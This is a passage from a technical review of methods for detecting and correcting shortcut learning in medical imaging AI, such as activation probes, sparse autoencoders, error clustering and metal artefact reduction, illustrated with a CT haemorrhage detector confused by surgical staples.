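A map can also provide the first hint of a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and its maps highlighted faces and hair. This led them to check the pictures, and they found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. That imbalance was evidence of a shortcut, as was the rise in accuracy on a more balanced test set, from 82 to 90 per cent, after they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set.

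Certifying that a detector has no shortcut requires knowing which features it relied on, even when its answer is correct. On a post-operative scan with a real bleed beneath the staples, the heat map would highlight the bleed and the detector would correctly flag the scan. Reviewers would have no reason to look further, even if the staples had contributed half the score.

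## Searching a model's internal features and its errors for unsuspected shortcuts

Every test so far checked whether a network relied on a feature somebody had already noticed, such as a drain, an ink mark or a staple. A network may also rely on features nobody has thought of. Researchers look for these in the numbers the network computes on the way to its score, and in the cases it gets wrong. Some of their methods still need a list of candidate features, though they can work through a long list with little effort, and others produce the candidates themselves.

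### Probes of a network's activations

Each layer of a network computes a new set of numbers from the image, called activations, and the last layer combines the final set into a score. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that learns to predict something else from the activations, such as whether the scan shows staples. The researcher freezes the network's weights before training the probe, so the probe can use only information already in the activations. If the probe succeeds on new images, the network encodes the feature.

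In the best-known example, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on chest X-rays and 0.96 on chest CT. Radiologists had generally assumed that race could not be identified from such images. The team could not find the feature responsible, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image.

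*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same team also probed a network trained to detect disease. The probe could predict race, and the team concluded that such networks might use race in their diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues repeated the probe on several networks, including two that had never been trained on medical images. The table gives the AUC for recognising each group on CheXpert X-rays.

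| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet the probe did as well on it as on the disease detectors. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". If the probe fails, the network probably doesn't use the feature, at least not in a form that a simple classifier could pick up, but success doesn't show that the network does use it. A probe for staples would presumably succeed on almost any network that receives a bone window, because metal is the brightest thing in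 the scan.

Running more tests of this kind doesn't settle the matter. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 shortcut detectors in one program. Most of the detectors it compares use only activations. In tests of 12 detectors on artificial activations, three reported a shortcut every time there was none. Requiring at least seven to agree removed these false alarms, but would also miss a weak shortcut that only five detected. On real chest X-rays from CheXpert, three to five of the ten more reliable detectors picked up the patient's sex, depending on the network. Even if all the detectors agreed, this would mainly show that the network encodes sex.

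### Whether a network uses what it encodes

One way to find out is to take the information away. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient attributes, using 230,697 chest X-rays and six networks. For each attribute, they worked out which part of the activations a weighted formula could predict from it, and subtracted that part. They then trained a new disease classifier on what was left and measured

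dependence = AUC with all the activations − AUC after the subtraction.

A probe could recognise sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the AUC for disease by less than 0.001. The probe's AUC for race was 0.83, and removing race lowered the disease AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recognise, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.018, the most of any attribute. How well a network encoded an attribute was therefore a poor guide to how much the classifier depended on it. The odds ratio between the attribute and the disease was a better guide, explaining about half of the variation in dependence.

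In the Sydney sample, the odds ratio between signs of surgery and a bleed is (20 × 424)/(25 × 58), or 5.8. On the logarithmic scale that Kim and colleagues used, this is 1.8, compared with an average of 0.23 for age, which was among their five most influential attributes. Signs of surgery would therefore be near the top of the list of things to check in a haemorrhage detector. The odds ratio can't be used to predict the size of the effect, because the relation between the two did not carry over reliably from one chest disease to another.

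The subtraction removes only what a weighted formula can find, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex from the remaining activations with an AUC of 0.97. It may also remove real evidence, since heart failure causes some of the chest findings that the classifiers had to detect, so a drop in AUC doesn't prove that a classifier used a shortcut.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how well a network encoded age instead of removing the encoding. They gave a network for detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) a second output that predicted the patient's age. During training, they either strengthened the corrections from this output, which made the network encode age better, or reversed them, which made it encode age worse. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings. For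 each network, they measured the error, in years, of a newly trained age probe and how much the network's error rates changed with the patient's age. If the network uses age as a shortcut, its error rates should become more even across ages as the probe gets worse.

They found a weak relation of this kind in the original NIH data, with a rank correlation of −0.22. When they dropped patients from the training set until those with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they matched the ages, the correlation disappeared. Networks that encoded age about equally well could behave very differently. Performance changed by 1.6 per cent per decade of life with the age-matched data and by 47 per cent with the skewed data.

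A network for classifying skin conditions encoded age strongly and recognised acne much less well in older patients. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Yet changing how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on the gap in performance (a correlation of −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne that looks different in older people or less reliable labels. Someone who saw only the correlation between age and acne and the uneven performance would probably have blamed a shortcut.

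To apply the test to staples, a developer would train many versions of a haemorrhage detector that encode surgery to different degrees, then check whether the versions that encode surgery better also flag more post-operative scans by mistake. A hospital can't do this with a finished product. The test also evaluates a training method rather than one particular network, and it doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is.

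Both methods need a named attribute, but Boland and colleagues use probes without one. They attach a probe to each of several layers and measure how confidently it predicts the disease label at that depth. Shortcut features make the label easier to predict, and those confined to one spot produce a different pattern across the layers from those spread over the whole image. The pattern may reveal that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause, such as a staple.

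### Concept directions

A probe shows whether the activations contain a feature. A concept activation vector goes a step further, by asking whether the score would rise if the activations moved towards that feature. The method comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). An analyst collects example images that show a concept and others that don't, runs them all through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. As *CX-ToM* sets out, the sensitivity of the score for an image x is then

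S(x) = ∇g(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) stands for the activations at that layer and g for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score. A positive S means that a small step towards the concept would raise the score. The usual summary is the share of images in a class for which S is positive. The analyst repeats the whole procedure with random sets of images, to see what values arise by chance.

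For "staple", the examples would be head slices with and without staples. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, which tested six concepts on microscope images, used at least 100 image patches for the concepts. *FastCAV* (2025) finds its chest X-ray examples by searching the radiologists' reports, but a report on a head scan may not mention staples. In Sydney, 44 per cent of the post-operative scans had a bleed, so a direction learned from ordinary scans with staples would partly point towards blood, and any good detector would be sensitive to that direction. Both sets should therefore contain only slices without a bleed.

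Even then, the result can be ambiguous. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, one for bright patches and one for metal, and the vector for "staple" is (0.6, 0.8) because staples come with streaks. In the first of two networks, the score rises by 2 for each unit of brightness and ignores metal, so the sensitivity is S = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. In the second, the score rises by 1.5 for each unit of metal and ignores brightness, so S = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Both networks have the same sensitivity to "staple", but the first makes look-alike errors and the second has learned a correlation shortcut. Simulated staples without streaks could help tell them apart. If these changed only the number for metal, the vector would be (0, 1), and the sensitivity would be 0 in the first network and 1.5 in the second.

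The closest medical parallel comes from endoscopy. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* tested the concepts "polyp" and "instrument" on a network that classifies gut images as normal or abnormal. Over 20 pairs of example sets, "polyp" scored 1 for the abnormal class every time, while "instrument" had no significant effect. This suggests that the network didn't rely on instruments. But instruments appeared in both classes, so they would have done little to help tell the classes apart, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would detect a network that did rely on them.

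*Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives more reason for doubt. It tested a melanoma network for sensitivity to possible confounders and at first found little, but the results depended on whether the example images included mirrored copies. In one case the paper declines to interpret the scores because the vectors might not represent the intended concepts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that some concepts show up better in earlier layers than in the late ones analysts usually choose, so a null result for staples might only mean that the analyst tested the wrong layer.

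A positive result can also be harmless. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a test on networks that grade diabetic eye disease. One of the concepts tested was scarring from laser treatment, which doctors use in their own diagnoses. According to the survey, researchers have made little use of concept methods in medical imaging.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for the concepts itself. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

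z ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.

Here z is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that direction in the image. Training adjusts the dictionary until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, while a rule forces nearly all the strengths to zero. Because only a few directions can be active for any one image, each tends to specialise. A person or a language model then looks at the images that activate a direction most strongly and names the direction.

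Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used this method to search for a shortcut in chest X-rays. Their training set had 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain, and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. An existing network, RAD-DINO, turned the X-rays into activations of 768 numbers, and a linear classifier learned to detect pneumothorax from them. The test set had 25 patients for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The classifier was right 33.3 per cent of the time on the combination it handled worst, compared with 56.0 per cent for one trained on balanced data.

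The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from the rest, and had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rate from 0 to 10 how likely each was to be a false cue rather than a sign of disease. Claude had no drain labels, but its instructions mentioned medical equipment as one kind of false cue. It gave 38 features a rating of 8 or more. Several marked drains, and others marked ECG leads, text printed on the image, or the black strip at its edge.

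To check these ratings, Fel and colleagues combined the suspicious features into eight directions and compared them with the direction that separates X-rays labelled as having a drain from those labelled as having none. The eight directions captured 98 per cent of the drain direction's length, whereas eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space would capture about 10 per cent. Retraining the classifier with a penalty for relying on the eight directions raised its worst result to the level of balanced training, and in several cases above it. The retraining result is better evidence than the language model's ratings because it shows that the features affected the classifier's errors.

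The search had more help than a hospital would have. The researchers built the eight directions from 600 X-rays balanced for drains in advance, and they chose their settings by accuracy in the worst-performing group. Both steps require knowing about the drains. The shortcut also predicted the label perfectly, whereas surgery only weakly predicts a bleed. With 25 patients in each group, one patient changes a group's accuracy in a single run by four percentage points.

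Other work suggests that the method can be used on CT. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on the activations of two networks, one biomedical and one general-purpose, for 909,873 CT and MRI images. The best autoencoder reproduced 94 per cent of the variation in the activations, and ten features were enough to keep up to 88 per cent of the performance on downstream tasks. The missing 6 per cent matters more than its size suggests when searching for rare shortcuts, because a feature for something that appears in one scan in a hundred does little to improve an autoencoder's overall reconstruction. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to a language model for radiology.

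If an autoencoder trained on a haemorrhage detector's activations had a feature that responded to staples, that would show only that the detector encodes staples. To test whether the detector relies on them to flag haemorrhage, someone would have to suppress the feature and see whether the flags disappeared. That requires access to the detector's activations, which commercial products don't normally give their users.

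### Sorting the errors into groups

A network's errors are easier to obtain than its activations. Slice discovery methods sort cases into groups with something in common and pick out the groups on which the network does badly. (A "slice" here is a subset of the data, not a CT slice.) *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists nine such methods. One of them, Domino (2022), represents each case using a separate network trained on pictures and text, so it can also propose a description of a group in words.

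In their own method, Olesen and colleagues take the activations just before the network's output, compress them to 128 numbers per image, and cluster the images with and without the disease separately. They rank the clusters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's score and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none). A person then looks at the best and worst clusters and tries to work out how they differ.

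For pneumothorax, the clusters suggested that the network was relying on chest drains, which were already a suspected shortcut. The paper's description of which clusters had more drains is the opposite of what a shortcut would produce, probably by mistake. The network's scores are clearer evidence, because they were higher for X-rays with a drain whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This result, which the subgroup comparisons described earlier lacked, largely answers the objection about severity, although a recently re-expanded lung may still look unusual.

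The drains also explained most of the difference in the network's performance between men and women in the CheXpert test set. Among patients there without a pneumothorax, 23 per cent of men had a drain, compared with 15 per cent of women. When the researchers equalised the proportion of men and women with drains, the difference in performance was no longer significant.

For atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), Olesen and colleagues looked through the clusters and noticed a feature that nobody had reported before, the cables of heart monitors. They then labelled 100 X-rays from each of the best and worst clusters.

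| | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| X-rays with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The top row resembles the staple report in that the network tended to score images containing a harmless object too high. In the bottom row, it made the opposite error and missed disease where the object was absent. The pattern fits a shortcut well, but it is only a correlation, because nobody removed the cables and ran the network again. Patients on a heart monitor are sicker, and many probably had their X-rays taken in bed, so the network could have reacted to something else. The method also depends on a person recognising what a cluster has in common, so it would fail for a feature that people can't see.

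Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) made a heat map for every picture in a class, shrank the maps to a common size, and grouped those with heat in similar places. In their best-known example, one group of horse pictures had its heat on a photographer's tag in the corner. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* notes that the method finds recurring patterns without prior knowledge but provides no statistical test of them. The method suits a tag that always appears in the same corner, but staples vary in position, so their maps might end up in several small groups or in none.

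### How many staple cases would form a cluster

A hospital could apply slice discovery to its own log of false positives. No published study gives the number of cases needed to form a cluster, but it can be estimated roughly. Olesen and colleagues choose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which justifies another cluster only if the improvement in fit exceeds a penalty for each parameter the cluster adds.

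Suppose that a log holds n false positives, each described by d numbers, and that m of them involve staples. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both groups be round and equally spread out, with their centres D standard deviations apart. A separate staple cluster then pays off when

m(1 − m/n)D²/2 − m ln(n/m) − (n − m) ln(n/(n − m)) > ½(d + 1) ln n.

The first term is the gain from giving the staple cases their own centre. The next two terms are the loss from dividing the cases between two clusters, and the right-hand side is the penalty for adding a cluster. With ten numbers per scan and the 101 false positives of the Geneva audit, seven staple cases would be enough to form a separate cluster if D is 4, and four if D is 5. In a log of 1,000 false positives, the cluster would need 15 cases if D is 4 and seven if D is 5. A longer log requires more staple cases, but they can be a smaller share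 of the total.

Geneva's 101 false positives accumulated over three months. If two of them had involved staples and that rate continued, the staple cluster would appear after about a year and a half when D is 4. Describing each scan with more numbers makes the cluster harder to find, unless the added numbers also separate the staple cases further from the rest. With 128 numbers, as in the chest X-ray study, and the same separation, a staple cluster could never appear in a log of 101 cases, but Olesen and colleagues had thousands of images to sort.

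A department that already suspects staples can count the false positives that show them. If 2 per cent of the scans without a bleed show staples, and staples don't affect the software's output, about two of the 101 false positives should show them. Six or more would occur by chance about one time in sixty. If the department checks twenty possible features instead of one, it should require at least eight cases before suspecting a shortcut.

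Like the Basel audit, both calculations give shares of errors, not error rates, because they use only a log of false positives. The hospital should therefore sort all its bleed-free scans into clusters and compare their error rates, as the chest X-ray study did. Without the product's activations, it would have to describe the scans with a public network, which might group them by features that the product doesn't use. A cluster found this way would probably contain recent craniotomies, where staples, streaks, gaps in the skull and trapped air appear together. The hospital could determine which of these the software had reacted to only by testing it on altered scans.

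## Experiments on remedies: image correction, training changes and added context

The right remedy for false haemorrhage flags on stapled scans depends on their cause. If the software mistakes streaks from the staples for blood, removing the streaks from the image addresses the error. If it has learned to associate staples with haemorrhage, retraining can weaken that association, but a hospital that has bought finished software can't retrain it. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on aneurysm clips and chest X-rays.

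### Correcting the streaks

Metal artefact reduction is software that tries to remove streaks from a CT image. Most programs use the sinogram, the scanner's full set of ray readings. They reconstruct an ordinary image, mark the pixels bright enough to be metal and work out which rays passed through them. Then they replace those rays' readings with estimates, reconstruct the image again and put the metal back in. *X‐ray CT metal artifact reduction using neural attenuation field prior* notes that the estimates can come from a mathematical filter or a neural network. Canon's program SEMAR uses linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the unaffected readings on either side of the replaced ones (Jabas, Abello Mercado and colleagues, 2023, *Single-Energy Metal Artifact Reduction (SEMAR) in Ultra-High-Resolution CT Angiography*).

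Near the skull, such an estimate can introduce a larger error than the one it removes. In a round skull with an outer radius of 80 mm, a ray that crosses a scalp staple and then grazes the skull 1 mm below its surface passes through 25 mm of bone. The neighbouring ray 1 mm further in passes through 36 mm, and the one 1 mm further out passes through none, so interpolating between them gives 18 mm. If water attenuates the beam at 0.2 per cm and bone has a density of 600 HU, the missing 7 mm make the new reading too low by about 0.09. In the earlier toy example, beam hardening in two staples caused an error of 0.06.

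Better programs reduce this problem. Siemens Healthineers' *Follow-up on an endovascular coiling embolization of a ruptured intracranial aneurysm* describes the company's iMAR program as combining a beam-hardening correction, "normalized" filling of the gaps and a step that preserves fine detail. Normalising generally means dividing the readings by those expected from a rough model of the same head without metal, so that the edge of the skull largely cancels out before the program fills the gaps by interpolation.

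Zopfs and colleagues studied 35 patients with clips or coils. Correction reduced the average bright artefact from 47 to 30 HU above normal tissue, but this difference could easily be due to chance. It also reduced the average dark artefact from 78 to 37 HU below normal tissue, which was just statistically significant. After correction, brain tissue under an average bright streak would therefore measure 50 to 70 HU, which still overlaps with fresh blood. Adding a second technique, which calculates how the image would look with X-rays of a single high energy, reduced the average bright artefact to 21 HU. Brain tissue under such a streak would measure 41 to 61 HU, mostly below the density of blood. The second technique needs a scanner that can separate X-ray energies, which many hospitals don't have.

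Correction works less well for clips than for coils, and staples probably resemble clips. Jabas and colleagues found that SEMAR improved the images of all 35 patients with platinum coils but only 58 per cent of the images with clips, nearly all of them titanium. It made the broadest streaks right beside the clips stronger. They explain that much of the artefact from coils comes from photon starvation, which SEMAR corrects well, while titanium clips mostly cause mild beam hardening. A single thin staple probably causes little photon starvation either.

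A row of staples is a further problem because it puts many small pieces of metal in the same slice. Sunwoo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Metal Artifact Reduction for Orthopedic Implants*, tested a Philips program on 42 clips and 5 coils in scans of the brain's arteries. Streaks improved for 17 per cent of the implants and got worse for 23 per cent, and new streaks appeared for 68 per cent. The new streaks affected 19 of the 21 patients with two or more metal objects in one slice, and 8 of the other 15. Philips designed the program for large implants such as artificial hips, and Sunwoo and colleagues suspect it doesn't always detect small ones.

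*Appropriate iMAR presets for metal artifact reduction from surgical clips* (2021) compared eight settings of the Siemens program on ordinary head scans of 22 patients after aneurysm surgery. The setting for brain coils reduced artefacts from the clips best but strengthened those from the titanium covers placed over holes in the skull. The setting for shoulder implants worked best for both together. The covers resemble scalp staples more closely than the other metal objects in these studies do, so a hospital that chose the brain-coil setting as the obvious one for head scans could make streaks from staples worse.

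Hakim, Pastore-Wapp and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency of Iterative Metal Artifact Reduction Algorithm (iMAR)*, report a much larger benefit for readers. Two neuroradiologists read 58 perfusion scans, which track injected dye through the brain. They were confident in their interpretation of 41 per cent of the scans before correction and 88 per cent after it, although they could tell which images had been corrected. In 57 of the scans, correction also created a dark rim around the metal and a bright rim outside that. Around a scalp staple, these rims would lie mostly in skin and bone, where a reader would be unlikely to mistake them for a bleed. Some patients had skin clips, but Hakim and colleagues did not evaluate the effect of correction on the clips. They found that correction worsened the artefacts from metal eye shields, which also sit outside the skull.

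Image correction can create new artefacts that mislead a radiologist. Beitia (2025) describes a patient whose corrected scan after spinal surgery showed dark zones around the screws, which at first suggested loosening or infection. The dark zones didn't appear in the uncorrected images. Zopfs and colleagues recommend using corrected images only for the area around the metal, because correction often created artefacts in parts of the brain that had been free of them.

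*Image-Domain CT Metal Artifact Reduction Using an Endpoint-Conditioned Diffusion Bridge* (2026) presents a newer method that needs only the finished image. An image generator converts the streaky image step by step into a clean one. It performed well on simulated pairs of images with and without streaks. Real patients had no metal-free image for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the generator had removed only streaks. On a head scan, it might also remove a thin layer of blood.

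No published study appears to have measured how metal artefact reduction changes a haemorrhage detector's false positives. Thalhammer and colleagues' success with sparse-view streaks is encouraging, but their correction network was trained on exactly matched images with and without streaks. If the scanner still held the raw X-ray measurements, a hospital could correct the scans its software had wrongly flagged and run them through the software again. It should also correct post-operative scans with real bleeds, to check that the software still flags them.

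### Withholding the flag after surgery

Some manufacturers exclude patients who have had recent surgery. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes American device clearances, Brainomix 360 Triage ICH isn't intended for patients who have had brain surgery or treatment inside the brain's vessels in the past six weeks. It is also unsuitable for scans with image features associated with coils or shunts. Surgeons usually take out scalp staples within about two weeks, so the six-week limit should cover almost everyone with staples from a craniotomy, but it doesn't cover patients with stapled scalp wounds from a fall.

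Aidoc's haemorrhage software has narrower limits. A model card (a standard summary of an AI product) on the website of HL7, a health data standards organisation, excludes scans with severe metal artefacts but doesn't list surgery as an exclusion, so scans showing staples with mild streaks would be acceptable input. The software's American clearance, which appears in Innolitics (2022), requires the labelling to discuss when the device may fail. But a warning in the manual doesn't stop the software from reading an unsuitable scan, so either the hospital has to withhold such scans or the software has to recognise them.

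A neural network could probably detect surgical staples on scout views, the flat X-rays taken before a CT, because staples are visible on them. *Deep Learning Detection of Aneurysm Clips for Magnetic Resonance Imaging Safety* used scout views from 280 head scans, half of them with clips, to train and test a similar network. It reports a mean sensitivity of 100 per cent for clips.

But withholding flags would lose many correct ones, because bleeds are common after surgery. Suppressing VeriScout's flags on the post-operative scans in Sydney would have removed 20 correct flags and one false one. Even if a program wrongly flagged one in five of the post-operative scans without a bleed, suppressing its flags would lose about four correct ones for each false one. It would usually be better to keep the flag and add a note that the scan shows signs of surgery.

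Adding post-operative scans to the training data would address the detector's unfamiliarity with them. VeriScout did well without such scans, so they aren't always necessary. To measure the benefit, a developer could train the same detector with and without them. If the added scans reduced the false-flag rate after surgery from 20 to 5 per cent, a test on about 75 bleed-free post-operative scans would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If such scans were as common as in Sydney, a hospital would collect 75 in about 1,600 consecutive head CTs.

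### Rebalancing and disentanglement

If the network has learned to predict bleeding from staples, the simplest remedy is to rebalance the training data. The developer trains the network more often on rare combinations, such as surgery without a bleed, until surgery no longer predicts the label.

Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with methods that change what the network encodes. In one task, the networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In 95 per cent of the training images, the patient was a man with fluid or a woman without it. In a second task, the networks had to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, and the shortcut was an image filter that the researchers had applied.

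One of the other methods was adversarial training, in which a second output tries to predict sex and the network learns to make it fail. Disentanglement instead splits the network's activations into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the shortcut, and minimises

L = L_class + λD(z₁, z₂).

L_class is the average classification error for disease and sex, D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ is the weight given to D. The table gives the AUC when the link between shortcut and disease was absent or reversed in the test images.

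| Training method | Chest, no link | Chest, reversed link | Eye, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did as well as any more complicated method, since a difference of 0.01 is well within the variation between training runs. A simple classifier could still recover sex from the disease part of the rebalanced network 67 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent after the combined method. The remaining information about sex made little difference to the diagnosis, which fits the earlier finding that networks often encode features they hardly use.

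A haemorrhage detector would probably gain less, because surgery is a much weaker clue. The odds ratio between surgery and a bleed was 5.8 in Sydney, compared with about 360 for the shortcut in Müller and Berens's training sets. They also tested weaker links on handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut, and saw no substantial benefit at odds ratios up to about 32.

Rebalancing also adds no new patients if the developer only repeats existing scans. In the Sydney sample, the extra 120 or so post-operative scans without a bleed would be copies of the existing 25. The network might memorise those 25 scans instead of learning that staples can occur without a bleed.

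### Weighting the worst group and learning from a teacher

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the training objective instead of the data. It minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest loss:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ(θ).

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, g for a group, n_g for the number of images in that group and ℓᵢ for the loss on image i, and the sum runs over the images in the group. For staples, scans would fall into four groups according to whether the patient had had surgery and whether there was a bleed. Suppose that the average loss is 1.0 for the 25 post-operative scans without a bleed and 0.2 for the other 502 scans in the Sydney sample. The ordinary average is 0.24, so the small group has little effect on it. Under Group DRO the objective is 1.0, and training concentrates on that group until another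 has a higher loss.

Boland and colleagues tested Group DRO against Just Train Twice, which trains a network once and then trains again with extra weight on the images it got wrong. They also tested their own method, in which a "teacher" network guides a "student". The teacher learns from a small set of images without the shortcut, and the student learns from the larger, biased set. Probes at several layers of both networks predict the disease, and the student minimises

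L = L_CE + Σ D_KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy, pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's predictions at layer i, and D_KL is zero when they agree. The task was to detect pneumothorax in 2,914 CheXpert X-rays, to which the researchers had added a small square that usually accompanied the disease. The table shows the difference in sensitivity between images that fitted this pattern and images that contradicted it, for two strengths of the link between square and disease. A network trained without squares had a difference of 0.02.

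| Training method | 95% link | 75% link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Group DRO | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Teacher and student | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Guidance at the intermediate layers was essential. When the square was perfectly linked to disease, the difference was 0.08 if the student matched the teacher at five of these layers, but 0.66 if it matched only the final output. On X-rays from another hospital, the student had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for a model trained in the ordinary way.

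The comparison favours the teacher, however, because it learned from a set of clean images a fifth the size of the original training data. The other methods had no such set, and Boland and colleagues didn't tune them for these images. A teacher trained on as little as 5 per cent of the data still reduced the bias, but by a smaller amount.

Choosing clean images for a haemorrhage detector would be difficult. If the developer left out every scan with signs of surgery, the teacher would never see a metal streak during training, so it might mistake streaks for blood and pass that error on to the student. A better set would include post-operative scans, with bleeds as common among them as among the other scans.

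### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer of the finished network on a small balanced set takes less computation than retraining the whole network. Fel and colleagues did something similar for the chest-drain shortcut, training only a linear classifier on top of an existing network. This approach can work only if the earlier layers already detect the disease.

Boland and colleagues' experiments suggest that the value of retraining the last layer depends on the shortcut. They gave a network ordinary training on images in which a square at a random position always accompanied pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.55 on test images where squares appeared equally often with and without the disease, and 0.70 on test images without squares. The network had evidently learned something about the disease, but the square overrode it. When the shortcut was noise across the whole image, the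 AUC on clean images was 0.49, no better than guessing, so a new last layer would have had little information about the disease to use. Surgery predicts a bleed so weakly that a haemorrhage detector must have learned a good deal about blood, so it is a reasonable candidate for this remedy.

### Learning from reports

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) trained a network to match each chest X-ray to its radiologist's report instead of to yes-or-no labels. They added symbols to 90 per cent of the training images, and in nine out of ten of those the symbols indicated the correct diagnoses. They then trained this network and an ordinary one further on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols, and tested both on 234 others.

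| First training | No symbols | Helpful symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.012 means that the ordinary network ranked almost every healthy patient above the sick ones. Further training on clean images had barely improved its AUC, which was 0.001 beforehand. The network trained on reports still used the symbols, but much less. Without symbols in training, learning from reports gave a lower average AUC than ordinary labels (0.812 against 0.867), mostly because of one condition, atelectasis.

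Matching images to reports might not help in the same way with staples. The reports never mentioned the added symbols, so encoding them did less to help the network match images to text. A report on a post-operative head scan usually mentions the craniotomy, often along with any blood. Training on such reports could therefore teach the network to recognise surgery and associate it with bleeding.

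Rebalancing, Group DRO, adversarial training and disentanglement all require the developer to record whether each training image shows the shortcut. Retraining the last layer requires these labels for only a small set of images, and the teacher method requires a small set known to be clean. Just Train Twice and training on reports need no shortcut labels. Labelling staples is not a great obstacle, because a program could find most of them by looking for metal outside the skull. Labelling is a much greater obstacle for shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

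### Adding the history or an earlier scan

Developers could also give the software the information that radiologists use to discount a streak, for example as a yes-or-no entry for recent brain surgery. But this entry would correlate with haemorrhage just as the staples do, and a network could use it even more easily.

To be useful, the entry must also make the network give less weight to bright lines near metal. In the earlier example, a faint line after surgery raised the probability of a bleed from 44 to 71 per cent. If such lines near staples are equally common with and without a bleed, the probability should stay at 44 per cent, below a threshold of 50 per cent. A network that adds one amount for surgery and another for the line would still give 71 per cent and flag the scan. To learn to discount these lines, it needs the same bleed-free post-operative scans that rebalancing requires.

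A developer could check whether the software uses the text as a shortcut by running each scan with the true history, with no history and with a false one, much as Babcook and colleagues did with human readers. If the software flags a normal scan of a patient who has never had surgery only when the record mentions a craniotomy, it is relying too heavily on the text.

Comparing a scan with an earlier one could help more with other errors than with staples. Calcium or thickened dura that was already there a year ago isn't a fresh bleed, and these two caused almost half of the false positives in Geneva and almost two thirds of those in Denmark. On the first scan after an operation, however, the staple streaks are as new as any fresh blood, so a program that looks for changes would highlight both. A second post-operative scan would be easier to compare with the first, because both would show the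 staples, but a slight tilt of the head could still line up different staples and move the streaks.
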